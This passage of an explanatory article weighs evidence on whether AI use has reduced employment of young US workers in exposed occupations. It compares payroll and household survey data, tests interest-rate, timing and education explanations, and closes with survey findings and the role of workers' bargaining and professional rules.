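Earlier versions gave a headline figure of 13%, then 16% (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025). Those figures came from a statistical model that adjusts for changes at each firm, so they can't be compared directly with the current 19%. By the simpler measure now in use, the shortfall was already 15% in July 2025.

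To separate automation from augmentation, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's classification of Claude conversations. They calculated how employment in each occupation changed with the share of automating conversations, the share of augmenting ones and the total amount of use, allowing for all three at once. The results below are for an occupation one standard deviation higher on each share, with standard errors in brackets:

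| Age group | More automating use | More augmenting use |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −9.8 points (1.8) | +1.6 points (2.1) |
| 26–30 | −3.6 points (1.3) | +1.0 points (1.9) |
| 41–49 | −0.8 points (1.0) | +2.4 points (1.0) |
| 50 and over | −0.6 points (0.9) | +1.5 points (0.8) |

Whether AI use is automating or augmenting seems to predict employment, at least for the youngest workers. With usage data from late 2025 and 2026, their figures are −8.4 for automating use and −1.0 for augmenting use, and the margins of error don't overlap. Augmenting use goes with no clear change in young workers' employment, so the table doesn't show that it protects them. The gains appear only among workers over 40, and they are small.

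These are patterns in how people use one company's chatbot, and the classification problems described earlier all apply. The sociologist Casilli raises one of them in *Young Workers Haven't Been Replaced by AI*, that people's prompts don't map onto occupations. Timing is also a problem, because the conversations behind the table took place about two years after November 2022, and much of the change in employment had already happened by then.

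Brynjolfsson and colleagues now write "complementary usage" instead of "augmentation." In the theory of economic growth, labor-augmenting technology lets the same workers produce as much as a larger workforce would. The credit analysts who judge risk in half the time are an example, and whether their firms then need fewer of them depends on demand.

The gap among young workers opened mainly because firms hired fewer of them. Separations (workers leaving or losing their jobs) fell in both exposed and less exposed occupations. Surveys of workers, such as WORKBank, can miss a fall in hiring because they don't include the people who would have got those jobs. Everyone already employed at a firm could truthfully report that AI augments their work while the firm stops recruiting juniors.

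### Interest rates, timing and age

In the most detailed critique, *Looking for the Ladder*, Google economists Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) point out that job postings in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT was released. The US central bank began raising interest rates that March. They also find it implausible that firms could have reorganized work around a chatbot within months. OpenAI did not release a version with security assurances for companies until August 2023, yet nearly half of the fall in young workers' employment in software and customer service had occurred by that June.

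Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, partly concede the point about timing. Once they allow for changes in each firm's total employment, the decline becomes significant only in 2024, and they attribute the earlier part at least partly to other causes. A decline from 2024 on is easier to connect with AI. But after they improved their data processing, the estimates that allow for firm-level changes were more sensitive to choices made in the analysis, though they still pointed in the same direction.

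Both sides of the argument about interest rates rely on the same earlier research by Gregor Zens and two co-authors. Iscenko and Curto Millet cite its finding that changes in monetary policy hit workers with easily automated tasks harder. Brynjolfsson and colleagues obtained the data and found that AI-exposed occupations are, on average, less sensitive to interest rates, partly because construction is very sensitive to rates and hardly exposed to AI. For young workers, allowing for this sensitivity only reduces the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points. The data come from before 2020 and mostly reflect industries that produce goods, so they may not show how the 2022 rate increases affected office work. The gap also kept widening after rates had peaked and begun to fall, which is stronger evidence against the interest-rate explanation.

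Iscenko and Curto Millet also show how a general hiring freeze can seem to target young workers. If an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65 and neither hires nor dismisses anyone for a year, the group aged 22 to 25 loses a quarter of its members, because everyone gets a year older and no new 22-year-olds arrive. The older groups stay the same size because younger workers age into them. Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo similarly argues that young people's difficulties are typical of a market in which firms do little hiring or firing (Fortune, 2026).

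This explains why a slowdown shows up first among the youngest workers, but it explains the difference between occupations only if hiring slowed more in the exposed ones for some reason other than AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21, where hiring patterns in exposed and less exposed jobs are more alike. But Iscenko and Curto Millet found that postings for junior jobs in exposed occupations had not fallen faster than postings for senior ones, as they should have if employers were replacing juniors with AI. Their data end in August 2025.

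### Education and the difference between industries

Controlling for education weakens the result more than controlling for interest rates does. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the gap for young workers shrinks from about 18 points to 9 and becomes only marginally significant. They give two possible reasons. Something else may have hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Or AI may be best at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, in which case controlling for education removes part of AI's own effect. The regression that separates automating from augmenting use doesn't control for education, so its results are less certain than their small margins of error suggest.

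The pandemic also distorted the period before ChatGPT. By mid-2020, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations had risen by about 13 points relative to the least exposed, and it has since fallen by about 30. Relative employment in November 2022 was about the same as before the pandemic, so the end of the boom explains the first 13 points of the fall but not the other 17.

A comparison with the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large household survey, is especially useful for judging sectors. It shows how much worse employment of young workers developed between 2022 and 2024 in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed:

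| Industries | ADP payroll records | American Community Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Professional, information and financial services | −23.1 points | −21.3 points |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 points | +24.5 points |
| All industries | −13.2 points | −2.2 points |

In white-collar industries, the payroll data and the household survey agree despite being very different sources, so measurement error in the payroll data is an unlikely explanation there. In education, health and public administration, they disagree even about the direction. The overall gap in the household survey is small enough to be due to chance. A revision to the population figures that the Census Bureau uses to weight survey responses explains part of the disagreement but is too small to explain all of it. For now, the claim that young people are losing jobs because of AI has reasonable support in finance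 or software and very little in hospitals or schools.

### Other tests of the link

Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (October 2025) found no sign that measures of exposure, automation or augmentation were related to US employment or unemployment. The gap among young workers was smaller then. An effect limited to young workers would also be hard to find in totals for all ages, since people aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample.

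Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic (2026) compared unemployment across occupations using the company's measure of observed exposure, which counts an automated use of a task fully and an augmenting use as half. They found no significant rise in unemployment since late 2022 in the most exposed quarter of occupations, compared with occupations that have no exposure. They estimate that their method would detect a difference of about one percentage point, so it should have detected a "Great Recession for white-collar workers," in which unemployment in exposed jobs doubled from 3% to 6%.

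However, workers aged 22 to 25 started new jobs in exposed occupations at a 14% lower rate than in 2022, though this result is only just statistically significant. This fits the payroll data, since a graduate who isn't hired may stay in an old job, take a different one or return to college without counting as unemployed.

Massenkoff and McCrory give augmenting use half the weight of automating use, which assumes that it threatens jobs half as much. This limits what their measure can reveal about the difference between the two. Augmenting use can save just as much labor as automating use, or lead to more hiring, as in the credit analysts' example. They report that official projections of job growth to 2034 are 0.6 percentage points lower for every 10 points of observed exposure. But the measure and the projections are both forecasts, so their agreement doesn't establish that either is right.

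The most recent evidence on graduates is reassuring. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, examined the summer of 2026, which they thought might be the first with enough AI use at work for an effect to appear. Unemployment among recent graduates did not rise significantly compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who want a job but have stopped looking as unemployed did not change the result. This doesn't contradict the payroll data, because graduates may have found work in less exposed occupations. But it suggests that a lack of openings in some occupations has not yet left many more graduates without a job.

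Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* advises reading even the most robust of these findings skeptically. Occupations that differ in AI exposure can also differ in other ways, such as exposure to tariffs or dependence on immigrant workers, and the results can change with the measure of AI that researchers choose.

### What executives and workers expect

The two employment forecasts from Yotzov and colleagues mentioned earlier cover different countries. Executives in four countries expected a 0.7% fall, while employees in the US alone expected a 0.5% rise. US executives expect a 1.2% fall, according to Allwork.Space's *AI Is Changing Work More Slowly Than Leaders Expected* (2026). The gap between executives and employees within the US is therefore 1.7 percentage points, compared with 1.2 points between the two earlier forecasts.

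Across the four countries, the executives expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over three years. Output would grow by less than productivity, so their firms would need fewer people. If prices fell by the same percentage as the labor needed per unit of output, these figures would imply a demand elasticity of about 0.6, close to the first row of the table of elasticities. If prices fell by less, demand would have to be more responsive to produce the same growth.

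The pattern across industries is also not what a reader would predict from task ratings. Executives in information, communications and administrative support expect larger productivity gains, but those in accommodation, food services, wholesale and retail expect larger job cuts. Hospitality also has the fewest workers who say AI saves them time. Hospitality executives may be thinking of robotics, which the survey counts as AI, or they may expect little extra demand.

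Executives at these firms have predicted their own sales and employment a year ahead quite accurately, which is a reason to take their answers seriously, but the effects of AI over three years are harder to forecast. Their answers also leave out firms that don't exist yet and the extra spending that higher incomes would bring, so the implied loss of 1.75 million jobs in the four countries is not a forecast for those economies as a whole.

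Workers' fears of losing their jobs follow their occupation's exposure to AI fairly closely. In Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), a fifth of the Claude users surveyed expressed concern about economic displacement. For every 10-point increase in an occupation's observed exposure, the share who thought AI was replacing them, or soon would, rose by 1.3 points. That share would be about 10 points higher among computer programmers, at 75% exposure, than in an occupation with no exposure. People in the most exposed quarter mentioned the worry three times as often as those in the least exposed quarter.

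These workers seem to have noticed where AI is doing the most, but their fear isn't an independent forecast of job losses. Programmers have also read more predictions about the end of programming than most people have. The survey covers only people with personal Claude accounts who chose to respond, and a Claude model inferred their occupation and level of worry from open-ended answers.

Fear was also high both among people whose work AI had sped up the most and among those it had slowed down. The second group includes artists and writers who found AI too rigid to help with their own work but still expected its spread to make work harder to find. Their worry is consistent with the model of supply and demand, because a client who is content with a generated illustration can stop paying for drawn ones even if illustrators refuse to automate their own tasks.

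### When do workers' wishes count?

Iscenko and Curto Millet cite an argument by David Autor and James Manyika that how far technology automates or augments an occupation is a choice. Employers mostly make that choice. Some people in Anthropic's survey complained that their employers had imposed AI on them, and a software developer said project managers had started handing out harder work once AI arrived.

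An employer still has to consider workers' wishes if ignoring them costs money. Suppose a publisher could save $40,000 a year by having AI produce its page layouts, but two of its ten designers would leave. If replacing each one costs $25,000, the publisher loses $10,000 in the first year, so it has a reason to consider the designers' preference, at least for a while. That reason is weaker when few other firms are hiring, as now, because designers who dislike the new system are less likely to leave. Workers also have some influence where they decide how to use a general chatbot, since the employer can't easily make them delegate a task they would rather do.

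Collective bargaining can turn workers' preferences into rules. The Writers Guild of America's 2023 contract, for example, bars Hollywood studios from requiring members to use AI for their writing. Such a clause matters most in fields like the arts, where WORKBank found the least desire for automation, but it covers only the union's members and the employers who signed. Freelance illustrators who compete for single commissions have no comparable way to refuse together. Neither do the young people whom firms aren't hiring, since a contract may protect every current employee's job and still let the employer stop hiring.

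Professional rules work differently because they apply whatever the worker wants. Massenkoff and McCrory give the example of authorizing drug refills and passing prescription information to pharmacies. This task counts as fully exposed in the 2023 ratings, and they agree that a language model could speed it up, but they had not observed Claude doing it. They list legal limits, the need for particular software and human checks among the general reasons why use lags behind what AI can do. A doctor who would gladly hand over every refill may still have to authorize them, so these rules can block automation that workers want.

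A rule that a qualified person must approve the result also doesn't determine how many people an employer needs. If a clinic has five staff preparing refill requests for one doctor to authorize, it could have AI prepare all the requests and still follow the rule. The doctor's task would count as augmented, but the clinic might no longer need any of the five staff.
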